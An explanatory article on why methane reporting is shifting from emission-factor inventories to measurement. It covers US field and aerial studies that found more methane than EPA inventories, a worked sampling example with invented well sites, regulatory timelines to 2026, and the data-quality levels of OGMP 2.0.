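# The Shift from Emission-Factor Inventories to Measurement-Based Methane Reporting

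## How methane emissions are estimated and what counts as measuring them

Methane reporting means stating how much methane an oil field, a company or a country emits in a year. For decades, companies and governments estimated this by counting equipment and multiplying by a standard emission figure for each piece. Field studies then found far more methane than these estimates showed, and the UN, the European Union and the United States began to ask for reports based on measurement. The US and the EU have since moved to postpone some of their requirements.

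Methane stays in the atmosphere for about 12 years, compared with centuries for carbon dioxide, but it absorbs far more energy while it is there. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Global Methane Tracker 2026* attributes nearly 30% of the warming since the Industrial Revolution to methane. Oil and gas operations release it through leaking valves and seals, through tanks and pipelines that vent gas by design or during maintenance, and through flares that burn gas incompletely.

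The IEA puts methane emissions from oil and gas at roughly 81 million tonnes in 2025, about 80% of them from extraction, gathering and processing, which the industry calls "upstream". Like nearly every methane total that a government or company has published, this figure is an estimate rather than an instrument reading, and the dispute is over how to make such estimates.

### Activity data times emission factor

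The basic calculation fits on one line:

Emissions = Σ (activity data × emission factor)

The activity data are counts or amounts, such as the number of valves on a site, the hours a compressor ran or the cubic metres of gas a field produced. The emission factor is an assumed average emission per unit of that activity, such as kilograms of methane per valve per hour. The Σ means that the two are multiplied for each kind of source and the results added up. An itemised estimate for a whole year is called an inventory. In the oil and gas worksheet of the IPCC (2019), the UN's climate science panel, activity data go in column A, the factor in column B and emissions in column C, calculated as C=A*B.

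The multiplication can be coarse or fine. The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0) is a voluntary UN programme that grades company reports on five levels of data quality, and its training slides give examples of both. In the coarse version, a company multiplies all the gas it produced by the country's average emissions per unit of gas. In the finer version, it multiplies the hours a compressor ran by the typical hourly emissions of that type of compressor. The finer version is still not a measurement, because nobody has checked whether that particular compressor leaks.

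US law has worked the same way. Pneumatic devices run on gas pressure and release a little gas as they work. Under the facility rule, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller in late 2024, an operator of gathering pipelines estimated these emissions by multiplying the number of devices by a factor from a table, the concentration of methane in the gas and the hours in service. The default for hours was 8,760, which is every hour of the year. An operator who used the defaults could fill in the form just by counting the devices.

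Emission factors are based on measurements. Researchers usually measure a sample of equipment or sites and take the average, which others then apply to equipment the researchers did not measure. A paper from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2004) described the methods countries used for methane from fuels, which ranged from default factors at the lowest level to "rigorous" methods with country-specific factors at the highest.

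Default emission factors can rest on very little evidence, as those for coal show. The IPCC's default for carbon dioxide from surface mines is the mean of values from Australia, Kazakhstan and Japan. Its average factor for methane from surface mines is 1.2 cubic metres per tonne of coal, and by expert judgement the true value could be three times higher or three times lower.

The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026 Documentation* explains how the agency estimates emissions for countries where it has no measured data, including Russia, the second-largest oil and gas producer on its list. For methane vented at conventional onshore oil fields, the agency takes the US figure, 0.34% of the oil by mass, and multiplies it by 1.8 to get 0.61%. The multiplier reflects factors such as the age of the infrastructure, the types of operator, the amount of flaring and the World Bank's scores for quality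 of government. The IEA then adds the large releases that satellites detect. The 0.61% is a scaled US figure, but a reader who saw it in a table of countries might easily take it for a measurement made in Russia.

Emission factors are used in both national inventories and facility reports, which are easy to confuse. A national inventory is a government's annual estimate of emissions for the whole country. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepares the US inventory for the UN climate convention, and it has to cover every source, including small old wells whose owners report nothing. A facility report covers one operation. Large US facilities file theirs under the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covers oil and gas in Subpart W. An inventory and facility reports can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same sort of factor.

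Factors are useful because they are cheap, need no instruments, and allow estimates for thousands of sites that no crew will ever visit. *A Blueprint for MRV*, a 2026 UN Environment Programme working paper by Carreras, Demeter and colleagues, firmly advocates measurement, yet it suggests that a regulator start with a factor-based inventory in the first year to learn what equipment exists and which standards to write first. But the formula leaves out maintenance, so a company can lower its reported emissions by owning fewer valves but not by looking after them better. Two companies that own the same equipment and run it for the same hours report the same emissions, even if one repairs every leak within a day and the other repairs none.

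### A thousand invented sites

Even a factor based on careful, recent measurement can be badly wrong, because methane emissions vary so much between sources. The IEA cites a study in which researchers detected no emissions at 55–60% of the production sites they visited, while the top 10% of emitting sources released about 90% of the methane. Super-emitters are the few sources that release a large share of the total, often because of a fault.

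In a made-up example, a region has 1,000 well sites. Of these, 950 emit 1 kilogram of methane an hour each, 45 emit 10 kilograms each, and 5 have serious faults and emit 300 kilograms each. The true total is 950 + 450 + 1,500 = 2,900 kilograms an hour, and the 5 faulty sites, 0.5% of all sites, emit just over half of it.

A research team that knows none of this picks 50 sites at random, measures each one perfectly, takes the average and multiplies by 1,000. The chance that its sample misses all five super-emitters is

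(950/1000) × (949/999) × (948/998) × (947/997) × (946/996) ≈ 0.77

In that case the team is averaging over the other 995 sites, which emit 1,400 kilograms an hour between them, or about 1.4 each. Its factor is therefore about 1.4, and its total for the region about 1,400 kilograms an hour, half the truth. If a super-emitter does turn up in the sample, the answer is wrong in the other direction:

| Super-emitters among the 50 sites | Chance | Typical estimate for the region (kg/h) | True total (kg/h) |
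|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 1,400 | 2,900 |
| One | 20% | 7,400 | 2,900 |
| Two or more | 2% | 13,000 or more | 2,900 |

The method is statistically unbiased, since the average of the estimates from every possible sample of 50 is exactly 2,900. But a team usually draws one sample, and more than three times in four that sample gives a figure far too low. Nothing in the data suggests a problem, because all fifty readings are 1 or 10. A team that does catch a super-emitter sees one reading of 300 among forty-nine small ones, and may well be tempted to drop it as a fluke.

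A bigger sample helps, but slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five, the team would have to visit about 450 of the 1,000 sites. Once the low factor is in a table, other people apply it to other regions for years, and counting their wells carefully doesn't correct the underestimate.

### What a measurement of methane is

Measuring emissions is the obvious alternative to assuming them, but "direct measurement" of methane rarely means metering all of it year-round, as it does for electricity or tap water. A meter on a pipe records only the gas that stays in the pipe. Someone has to look for the methane that matters here, which escapes from sources such as a worn seal, a tank hatch or a badly burning flare.

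Methane can be measured at two scales. Source-level measurement covers one emitting component or process, such as a single tank vent. Site-level measurement covers everything a whole facility emits, usually from an aircraft, a drone, a vehicle or a satellite. Source-level measurements show an operator what to fix, but ground crews measure only the sources they know about and can reach. Carreras and colleagues point to studies in which the sum of such measurements was lower than what aircraft measured. Aircraft can detect methane from sources nobody had listed, but often can't pinpoint the component that emitted it.

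Site-level figures also involve more calculation than the word "measurement" suggests. Most of these instruments detect how much methane is in the air. To convert that into kilograms per hour, an analyst needs the wind speed, which is itself uncertain. The result applies only to the minutes of the overflight, but an annual report has to account for the whole year, or 8,760 hours.

Suppose a tank hatch stands open for ten days a year. One annual visit on a random day has less than a 3% chance of finding it open. If the visit falls within those ten days and the operator assumes the hatch leaked all year, the report overstates that leak by a factor of about 36. A measured annual total is nearly always extrapolated in this way, from brief measurements at some sites to unvisited sites and the rest of the year.

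Satellites make the stretch plain. In the best-covered regions, the Middle East and Australia among them, TROPOMI, an instrument that maps methane over the whole globe, could make direct measurements every three to five days in 2025, according to the IEA; cloud or other interference ruled out the rest. The agency scales up the large releases it has data for to a full year, and does so for any country with at least ten usable days. Small releases are a different matter. TROPOMI detects sources above about 5 tonnes an hour, and the sharper satellites whose data the IEA adds go down to about 1 tonne. The five super-emitters in the invented region, at 300 kilograms an hour each, would have escaped them all. (Some commercial satellites can find smaller plumes, over much smaller areas.)

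Measured totals also disagree with each other. The IEA notes two measurement-based studies of methane emissions from US oil and gas operations, from the well through processing and long-distance transport. Their totals are around 21 million tonnes and 15 million tonnes, so the higher is about 40% above the lower.

Measurement is still useful because more and better sampling can reduce these errors, whereas applying an emission factor more often doesn't make it more accurate. Carreras and colleagues say that current technologies have low precision at any single site but characterise a whole population of sites well enough, provided that the operator picks sites at random within each type, returns often enough to catch intermittent emissions, and uses instruments that can detect about 90% of the emission distribution.

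A bottom-up estimate adds up emissions source by source, while a top-down estimate infers a total from methane observed in the air. An operator can build a bottom-up inventory entirely from source-level measurements, so "bottom-up" does not mean "unmeasured", though people sometimes use it that way. The top-down figure is sometimes the lower of the two. For China's coal mines, the IEA reports a bottom-up estimate of 21.4 million tonnes, based on factors specific to each mine, and a satellite-based estimate of around 14 million. When data from MethaneSAT, a satellite that operated from March 2024 to June 2025, became available, the IEA lowered its methane intensities (methane emitted per unit of fuel) for Algeria, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates and raised them for China and Uzbekistan.

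In reconciliation, the operator adds up its source-level measurements, compares the sum with an independent site-level measurement, looks for the reason for any gap and corrects the inventory. In another invented case, the sources on a site add up to 40 kilograms an hour, but an aircraft measures 100, give or take 30. A crew goes back and finds an unlisted tank vent that emits 45. The new sum, 85, is within the aircraft's margin of error, so the remaining 15 may be error or a leak still to be found. Carreras and colleagues would let the operator record such a remainder under a separate heading such as "other" at first, and move it to its proper source as the data improve. Reconciliation depends on going back to look, because an operator who only scaled up every line of the inventory to match the aircraft would get the total right without finding the vent.

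Monitoring (or measurement), reporting and verification (MRV) rules specify how an operator must quantify its emissions, what it must report, and who checks the report.

### Main steps, 1996 to 2026

- 1996: The IPCC revises its guidelines for national inventories. Many countries go on to estimate methane from fuels with the methods in them, default factors included.
- 2008: Under a mandate in that year's appropriations act, the EPA has to set up what becomes the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, as the law firm Sidley's *EPA Proposes Overhaul of Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* recounts.
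- 2018: The journal *Science* publishes an assessment of methane from the whole US oil and gas supply chain, one of the field studies that find more than the inventories show.
- November 2020: OGMP 2.0 starts.
- 2021: More than 100 countries join the EU and the US in the Global Methane Pledge, to cut methane emissions from human activity by 30% by 2030.
- 2022: The US Inflation Reduction Act creates a charge on methane from oil and gas.
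- 2024: The EPA revises Subpart W. The EU Methane Regulation enters into force on 4 August.
- 4 July 2025: President Trump signs a law under which the charge applies only to emissions from 2034 on, according to the EPA.
- 16 September 2025: The EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposes to end reporting for most industries and for gas distribution, and to suspend the rest of Subpart W until reporting year 2034. Eleven months later Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, still describes the overhaul as expected.
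- 19 November 2026: EU negotiators reach a provisional deal, which the Council of the EU's *Methane regulation* (2026) announces. Importers' MRV duties move from January 2027 to January 2029, as The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reports.
- 26 November 2026: The European Parliament approves the deal by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026). The Council has yet to give its formal endorsement.

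## Field studies that found more methane than the inventories

In the United States, researchers usually compare their field measurements with the EPA's national inventory, and for more than a decade most have found the inventory too low. Published ratios of measured to inventory emissions range from about 1.5 to 5, because the teams measured different places and compared their results with different parts of the inventory.

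### The measurements behind the old factors

Many of the inventory's factors date from the 1990s, when the EPA and the Gas Research Institute, an industry research body, studied leaks from gas equipment. In *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*, Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021) re-examined the underlying data and found few measurements behind the factors. For equipment leaks in western fields, the EPA had used 445 measurements, some of them from refineries and fuel terminals. For eastern gas fields, it had about 100 measured leaks. The East produced less than 5% of US gas at the time, but about 28% by 2021. Most US oil and gas now comes from shale, but it did not when these leaks were measured.

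Brandt and colleagues reviewed the field evidence in *Science* in 2014. According to Rutherford and colleagues, the review showed that national estimates from large-scale field studies were about 1.5 times the inventory. That ratio was hard to interpret on its own because many of the studies were top-down. An aircraft over a gas field also picks up methane from cattle and landfills, and a regional total doesn't show which line of the inventory is wrong.

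### Whole sites, checked from aircraft

*Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) drew on the many measurements that research teams made between 2012 and 2016. Alvarez and several co-authors worked for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US environmental group that campaigns for methane rules. Other co-authors came from universities and government laboratories. EDF scientists also led some of the later surveys.

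The team relied mainly on site-level measurements, which crews took downwind of facilities with little or no warning to the operators. They then fitted statistical distributions to the readings, including the few very high ones, and used these distributions to estimate national emissions for 2015.

| Part of the supply chain | Alvarez and colleagues (million tonnes, 2015) | EPA national inventory (million tonnes, 2015) |
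|---|---|---|
| Production | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gathering | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Processing | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Transmission and storage | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Local distribution | 0.44 (taken from the EPA) | 0.44 |
| Total, with refining and oil transport | 13 | 8.1 |

The team's total was 63% above the EPA's and equal to 2.3% of the gas the country produced. Production sites accounted for about 4 million of the 5 million tonnes separating the two estimates. The margins of error don't overlap, since the low end of the team's estimate was about 12 million tonnes and the high end of the EPA's was about 10 million. For the pipes under city streets, the team used the EPA's figure, which it considered a lower bound.

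Scaling up from sites could also have introduced errors, so the team compared its results with top-down estimates, mostly from aircraft, for nine producing areas with about a third of US gas output. Across the nine areas together, the two methods differed by 11% (95% confidence interval −17% to 41%). The interval is wide, but the agreement is still reassuring because measurements from a van parked downwind of one site and from an aircraft flying around a whole gas field have quite different weaknesses.

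### Rebuilding the inventory part by part

Alvarez and colleagues attributed the inventory's low estimate to its sampling, which they believed missed malfunctions. Rutherford and colleagues, led from Stanford University, repeated the inventory's calculation with better data to test whether adding up emissions from individual components could ever give an accurate total.

The researchers collected about 3,700 source-level measurements from six studies. For each kind of equipment, such as a wellhead, a computer drew leaks at random from that collection, based on how many valves and connectors the equipment has and how often such parts leak. It then did the same for the equipment at about a million US wells, and repeated the whole calculation 100 times. Because the leaks came from real measurements, simulated sites occasionally had a huge leak, as real sites do.

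The result for onshore production sites was 6.6 million tonnes of methane in 2015, against 3.6 million in the inventory. The higher figure equals 1.3% of gas output, close to the 1.4% that Alvarez and colleagues found. So a bottom-up inventory can match site-level measurements if its input data are good.

Working by component also let the team see where the difference lay. Tanks emitted about 2.3 million tonnes more than the inventory allowed, and leaking equipment about 1.4 million more. (These add up to more than the total gap because the inventory was higher than the new estimate for some other sources.)

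A gas wellhead in the West shows how the leak figures came apart. Its emission factor is the product of three numbers:

Emission factor = number of parts × share of parts that leak × average size of a leak

The new emission factor was 3.4 kilograms of methane a day, compared with the EPA's 0.7. A leaking connector, valve or open-ended line emitted five to seven times as much in the newer data as in the EPA's, and each wellhead had more of these parts. A smaller share of the parts leaked, which offset some of the difference.

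The inventory underestimated methane from oil storage tanks because it made little allowance for equipment faults. Oil arrives at a tank with gas dissolved in it, and the gas escapes as the pressure falls. The inventory took its tank emissions from operators' filings under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, and operators had calculated those emissions with simulation software from readings such as temperature and pressure. The only fault clearly included was one kind of stuck valve upstream of the tank. But gas also escapes through open roof hatches, failed relief valves and rust holes. In the data Rutherford and colleagues used, unintended releases from tanks were about ten times larger than the inventory assumed and about ten times more frequent, so total emissions from these releases were nearly a hundred times higher.

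All of those tank measurements came from one campaign around Fort Worth, Texas, in 2011. Other ground and aerial surveys confirm that open hatches are common, but the largest part of the gap is still extrapolated from one gas field. The stated range of 6.1 to 7.1 million tonnes covers only random sampling error, not the risk that this field is unrepresentative. The estimate of 2.3 million tonnes for tanks has much less independent support than the 6.6 million total, which is backed by site-level studies.

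### A million measurements from the air

In March 2024 Sherwin and colleagues published *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* in *Nature*. The New England News Collaborative (2024) gives the exact count as 986,238 measurements, in six producing areas with about half of US onshore oil output and 29% of gas output. Aircraft of this kind see only the larger plumes, so the team simulated the smaller emissions and added them. On average, 2.95% of the gas produced escaped as methane, against 1.01% in the EPA's inventory. (The team has since released data and code for a correction to the paper, so 2.95% is the figure as first published.)

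According to Axios' *Methane emissions are triple government estimates* (2024), between 0.05% and 1.66% of well sites released most well-site methane. Pipelines, compressor stations and other facilities between the wells and the main transmission network contributed 18–57% of emissions, depending on the region.

News reports described this as "three times the government's figure", which is easy to mistake for a national result, but Sherwin told The Durango Herald that the team did not calculate a national average. The six regions hold a much larger share of the country's oil than of its gas, and oil fields tend to lose a larger share of their gas than gas fields do. Comparing these regions with the national figure of 1.01% is therefore likely to give a larger ratio than measuring the whole country would.

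### MethaneAIR and MethaneSAT

Aerial surveys that detect individual plumes have to rely on a model to estimate emissions from small sources. MethaneAIR, an instrument that EDF and Harvard scientists flew on a business jet in 2023, also measures the combined emissions from small sources. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) reports 32 flights over 12 basins between June and October 2023. The surveyed areas produced 70% of the oil and gas in the contiguous United States.

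Each flight covered about 10,000 square kilometres in two hours. The analysts first picked out individual plumes of more than about 200 kilograms an hour. They then used a wind model to estimate the pattern of emissions on the ground that would best explain the remaining methane. Finally, they subtracted the methane emitted by livestock, landfills and coal mines, mostly using estimates from earlier studies.

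Oil and gas accounted for the remaining 7.9 million tonnes a year, or 1.6% of the gas produced. The Environmental Defense Fund had earlier announced an estimate of 7.5 million tonnes, with the same loss rate. The EPA's map of its inventory shows 1.6 million tonnes for the same areas, or 0.4% of the gas produced, so measured emissions were about five times as high.

MethaneSAT was built to do the same from orbit, in scenes 220 to 440 kilometres wide. In the latest peer-reviewed survey of this kind, *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (May 2026) combined 33 MethaneSAT scenes of six regions. They estimated oil and gas emissions in the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico, the largest US oil field, at 408 tonnes of methane an hour, with a 95% confidence interval of 303 to 516. That was four times the figure on the EPA's map. Their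 estimate was also four times the EPA's for the Eagle Ford basin in Texas, and twice the EPA's for California's San Joaquin basin.

The San Joaquin result is shaky. In a separate analysis, the MethaneSAT team estimates that oil and gas there emit 18 tonnes an hour, about 20% above the EPA's figure, while Williams and colleagues estimate 30. They attribute only about a quarter of the methane over the region to oil and gas and most of the rest to farming, so a modest change in how analysts divide the methane between sources can double the oil industry's share.

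### How large the national gap is

Put side by side, the US results seem to show a gap that has grown since 2015.

| Study | What the team estimated | Result | EPA figure it used for comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Whole US supply chain, 2015 | 13 million tonnes | 8.1 million tonnes, same scope | 1.6 |
| Rutherford and colleagues | US onshore production sites, 2015 | 6.6 million tonnes | 3.6 million tonnes, same scope | 1.8 |
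| Sherwin and colleagues | Six regions | 2.95% of gas produced | 1.01%, national average | 2.9 |
| MacKay and colleagues | Flown areas of 12 basins, 2023 | 7.9 million tonnes | 1.6 million tonnes, same areas in 2020 | 4.9 |
| Williams and colleagues | Permian basin, 2024–2025 | 408 tonnes an hour | Same area in 2020 | 4 |

Most of the growth comes from the choice of comparison. MacKay and colleagues point out that the EPA's map puts only 21% of onshore oil and gas methane inside the areas they flew over, although 70% of production takes place there. The map puts the other 79%, or 6.1 million tonnes, in the rest of the country. They suggest that the EPA's factors may not suit every basin. A factor per gas well, for instance, assigns the same emissions to a worn-out well as to a new one that produces a hundred times more, which shifts the map's methane towards places with many old wells. If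 they are right, part of the fivefold gap arises because the map puts methane in the wrong places.

Their numbers allow a rough national estimate. The EPA attributes 1.6 million tonnes to the flown areas and 6.1 million to the rest of the onshore oil and gas industry in the contiguous states. Its total of 7.7 million tonnes is slightly less than the 7.9 million the jet found in the flown areas alone. If the unflown areas, with about 30% of production, emit as much per unit of production as the flown ones, the national total is 7.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 11.3 million tonnes, about 1.5 times the EPA's. If the EPA is instead right about the unflown areas, the total is 7.9 + 6.1 = 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the EPA's. The MethaneSAT team's review of 2025 cites an EDF-led estimate of roughly 15 million tonnes for the continental US, or 1.9 times the EPA's. These estimates put national emissions at 1.5 to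 2 times the EPA's figure, close to what Alvarez and colleagues found in 2018. The larger ratios are for particular regions.

The loss rate may well have fallen in the meantime. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* uses satellite and surface data to show that US methane emissions per unit of gas declined steadily after 2010, while total emissions varied more from year to year than official figures did. An inventory can still underestimate emissions by the same factor as the loss rate falls.

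The evidence is patchier outside the US. *Modeling Methane Intensity of Oil and Gas Upstream Activities by Production Profile* (Peyle, Ben Rejeb-Mzah and colleagues, 2024) cites a satellite study that found a 30% shortfall in the oil and gas emissions that countries report to the UN, and a British study that found the national inventory was too low by a factor of five.

### Time of day and season

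The most serious challenge to the aircraft studies came from the Fayetteville shale, a gas field in Arkansas. Gas wells collect liquid as they age, and crews clear it by opening the wells and letting the gas blow it out. They do this in working hours, which is also when research aircraft fly, so the aircraft could measure emissions that are higher than the daily average.

In a hypothetical example, a field emits a steady 10 tonnes of methane an hour, and well-clearing adds 6 tonnes an hour for eight hours a day. An afternoon flight during well-clearing would measure 16 tonnes an hour, but the daily average is 12. A researcher who multiplied the afternoon reading by 8,760 hours would overstate annual emissions by a third, and might wrongly conclude that an accurate inventory had missed a quarter of the methane.

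Researchers on both sides accept that this can happen but disagree about how far it applies elsewhere. Rutherford and colleagues think it unlikely to hold nationally because the Fayetteville had an unusual amount of well-clearing, and Alvarez and colleagues also considered daytime bias an unlikely explanation for the gap. The component-by-component work gives a better reason to doubt it. If daytime well-clearing explained the national gap, it should appear as a large missing source in Rutherford and colleagues' total, but it doesn't. The large missing sources are tanks and leaks, and a hatch left open vents at night as well as during the day.

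It is still unclear how well the newer surveys represent emissions at night. Sherwin told The Durango Herald that emissions might be lower at night, when his team had no measurements, and MacKay and colleagues give the same warning about their two-hour flights. This affects MethaneSAT's scenes a little less, because the analysts trace methane back over as much as 28 hours, and some of it will have been emitted the night before.

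Seasonal differences may have the opposite effect. *An Unexpected Seasonal Cycle in U.S. Oil and Gas Methane Emissions* reports that methane levels at monitoring sites near oil and gas fields in Oklahoma and Texas rise in winter, and attributes the rise mainly to higher emissions. MethaneAIR flew only from June to October, so its annual total is too low if the winter rise is real and widespread.

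### Where the figures agree, and how much basins differ

In some places, researchers found little or no more methane than the inventories listed. Technology Networks reports that Sherwin's team estimated emissions at or below the EPA's figures in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado. In the Barnett shale of Texas, MacKay and colleagues found oil and gas emissions 1.3 times the figure on the EPA's map, a difference within their margin of error.

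The Pennsylvania result may partly depend on which EPA figure it is compared with. Sherwin and colleagues' lowest regional loss rate was 0.75%, in a productive gas region, and MacKay and colleagues found 0.9% for the Appalachian basin, which includes much of Pennsylvania. Both rates are below the EPA's national average of 1.01%. But the EPA's own map gives a lower figure for the Appalachian basin than MacKay and colleagues measured from their jet, as it does for all 12 basins.

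In February 2026, the MethaneSAT satellite team published an overview of 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* describes it as an initial assessment. Overall, emissions were 50% above the EPA's inventory and EDGAR, a global emissions database. They were three times the inventory figures in regions where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but on average 30% lower than the inventories in regions that produced mainly oil. The oil-region figure is the clearest contrary result, and it shows that factor-based inventories can be too high as well as too low. A government that multiplied every line of its inventory by 1.6 would therefore make some of them less accurate.

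Loss rates also vary widely between basins. In the MethaneAIR results they run from 0.9% in the Appalachian and Haynesville-Bossier basins to 7.9% in the Piceance in Colorado, and in Sherwin and colleagues' six regions they range from 0.75% to 9.63%. Some of this variation comes from the metric itself. In *Methane by the Numbers*, Johnson, Conrad and colleagues (2026) show that loss rates mislead when a basin produces mostly oil, because they attribute all the methane to the gas and none to the oil. In Williams and colleagues' data, the Zagros region of Iran and Iraq loses 18.6% of the gas it markets and the Permian 2.6%, yet both emit 0.16 kilograms of methane per gigajoule of total energy, including oil.

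Other differences are real, such as the one between the New Mexico and Texas sides of the Permian. Williams and colleagues found a loss rate of 1.3% in New Mexico and 3.1% in Texas. The gap remains within the Delaware, a single part of the basin, where the rates were 1.0% in New Mexico and 2.8% in Texas. A plausible reason is that New Mexico requires operators to capture their gas and Texas has no comparably strict rule, though the satellite data cannot prove it.

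### Why the inventory came out low

Most of these researchers attribute the gap mainly to missed super-emitters. In *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017) simulated the emissions of every component on production sites in the Barnett shale. Their total was only two-thirds of the one from site-level measurements. Some operations release a lot of gas by design, but they happen less than a tenth as often as needed to explain the number of high emitters crews found, which leaves malfunctions as the remaining explanation.

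Alvarez and colleagues describe an aerial infrared survey that fits this account. Of about 8,000 production sites, 4% had at least one large visible plume, and 90% of the plumes came from tank hatches and vents. The camera never detected emissions from pneumatic controllers or equipment leaks, the two largest categories in the EPA's inventory. These sources may still emit a lot in total, because the camera could detect only plumes above roughly 3 to 10 kilograms an hour.

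Outdated emission factors and missed super-emitters are hard to separate as explanations for the gap. Alvarez and colleagues recalculated production emissions with newer component measurements, got a total within about 10% of the EPA's, and concluded that outdated factors were unlikely to explain the gap. Three years later, Rutherford and colleagues closed most of it with newer component data, using a larger collection of measurements and treating failed tanks separately. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Small samples tend to miss the rare large leaks, as in the invented region of 1,000 sites, so an old factor can be too low because it missed them.

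Studies disagree on how much of the total comes from super-emitters. The IEA's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* reports that they made up about half of emissions in the New Mexico part of the Permian, but only 10–20% at 940 US facilities with continuous monitors. The MethaneSAT team's review of 2025 attributes 70% of US onshore oil and gas methane to sources emitting less than 100 kilograms an hour.

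The findings conflict partly because studies define large and small sources differently. Figures from Alvarez and colleagues imply that an average production site emits about 1.5 kilograms of methane an hour. A tank that vents 50 kilograms an hour emits more than thirty times that average, and an inventory crew that missed it would calculate an emission factor that was much too low. Yet the same tank is a small source in a count with a threshold of 100 kilograms an hour. Operators who install continuous monitors may also run better-maintained sites than most. Measurement methods still vary too, and the IEA notes that results differed by up to a factor of ten in one test with known releases.

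Errors in equipment counts seem to matter less, at least for leaks. Rutherford and colleagues' figures for equipment per well were nearly the same as the EPA's. But they relied heavily on the same early-1990s data as the EPA for the number of parts on each piece of equipment, so an error in those data would affect both estimates, and comparing them would not reveal it. In the British study that Peyle and colleagues cite, incomplete activity data were among the reasons for the fivefold gap.

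Some sources were missing from the inventory. It left out most emissions from gathering, the network that takes raw gas from wells to processing plants, until researchers published measurements of them. By the time of the 2018 assessment, the EPA estimated gathering emissions at 2.3 million tonnes and Alvarez and colleagues estimated them at 2.6 million, which suggests that a gap can shrink quickly once the inventory lists a source separately. Gathering pipelines may still be undercounted. Peyle and colleagues cite an aerial study of the Permian with emission factors 14 to 52 times the EPA's. Open tank hatches are a similar case, and Rutherford and colleagues recommend a new emission factor for them.

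On-site measurements may understate emissions because researchers need the owner's permission, and owners of well-run sites are more likely to give it. Workers may also take more care, or fix a leak, when they know a team is coming. Alvarez and colleagues consider this bias plausible and very hard to measure, so they preferred unannounced readings from outside the fence. They also examined a suspected fault in a widely used leak-measuring instrument and concluded that it could not account for production emissions more than twice the official figure.

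### Biased methods and dishonest reports

These studies establish bias in the US national inventory about as firmly as field science can, since site-level, component-level and aerial work all found bias in the same direction. They do not establish dishonesty by any company or agency, because people who follow a biased method correctly still get the wrong answer. Dishonesty would require someone who knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the true figure was different.

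People who cite them often slide from one to the other. "The industry emits far more methane than they or government agencies admit," Rob Jackson, a Stanford climate scientist who had no part in Sherwin's study, told the Associated Press (2024). "Admit" implies that they knew. But Rutherford and colleagues reproduced the shortfall from the data and factors that the EPA used, without having to suppose that anyone had hidden anything. An operator who ran the approved software on a tank with an open hatch would have filed a figure that was far too low and followed the rules in doing so. That defence gets weaker with time, as an agency or company that keeps a factor after several teams have shown it to be low has made a choice. (The EPA has in fact revised some of its factors.)

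The national inventory gap reported by Alvarez and colleagues has also been used to criticize facility reports. In October, Fattor (2025) cited their paper on behalf of EDF in *Testimony Opposing EPA's Proposed Repeal of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, as evidence that the EPA's earlier reporting methods under Subpart W had missed a great deal of methane. The paper's 63% gap is with the national inventory. The inventory takes its tank figures from facility reports, and both use the same kinds of factor, but the paper did not compare any facility's report with a measurement of that facility.

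The aerial surveys could not easily have caught a false report either. MacKay and colleagues and Williams and colleagues published totals for basins and counties, where many operators work, and Sherwin's team used anonymous measurements. To catch a false report, someone would have to compare a named company's filing with measurements of that company's sites from the same year, and then find out what the company knew when it filed.

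## Company reports under the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0

The more than 160 oil and gas companies in OGMP 2.0 have agreed to compare their inventories with independent measurements of their sites and to send the results to the United Nations. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the partnership through its International Methane Emissions Observatory. According to UNEP's *The partnership*, the Climate and Clean Air Coalition launched the original partnership at the 2014 UN climate summit. In November 2020, UNEP, the European Commission and a group of companies relaunched it with stricter requirements.

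A company joins for free by signing a memorandum with UNEP. It sets itself a target for cutting methane and files a report by 31 May each year. It has three years to bring the assets it operates up to the required data quality, and five years for assets that it part-owns but others operate. An asset can be a single gas plant, an offshore platform or a whole producing region. Both periods start the year after joining, so a company that signed in 2022 had until May 2025 for the assets it operates and has until May 2027 for those operated by others. The deadlines apply only to "material" assets, the largest emitters that together account for 95% of the company's emissions.

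### The five levels

At Level 1, a company reports one figure for a whole asset or for everything it owns in a country. At Level 2, it divides the figure into broad categories, which for oil and gas fields are venting, flaring, leaks and energy use. In the example in the OGMP 2.0 training slides, the company multiplies the national average emissions per unit of gas by the share that the IPCC attributes to vents. The result looks more detailed than a Level 1 figure but contains no new information about the company's sites.

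At Level 3, a company reports emissions separately for each type of source. The slides list 14 core sources, such as compressors, storage tanks and flares, and the company has to know how many of each it has or how long they run. It still uses generic emission factors.

At Level 4, the company replaces the generic factors with estimates specific to its own equipment, and from this level on it must state how uncertain each estimate is. It can leave some sources at Level 3. Under UNEP's *Reconciliation and Uncertainty (U&R) in methane emissions estimates for OGMP2.0* (2022), Level 4 estimates must cover at least 70% of an asset's emissions, and a company that covers less than 90% is expected to explain why. According to the more recent account by Carreras and colleagues, UNEP's staff check that the estimates cover at least 90%.

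This rule can miss large sources because the company decides which sources matter by ranking them with the best data it has, which may be generic factors. If the factor for tanks is far too low, as it was in the US inventory, the tanks may end up in the small remainder that nobody has to examine.

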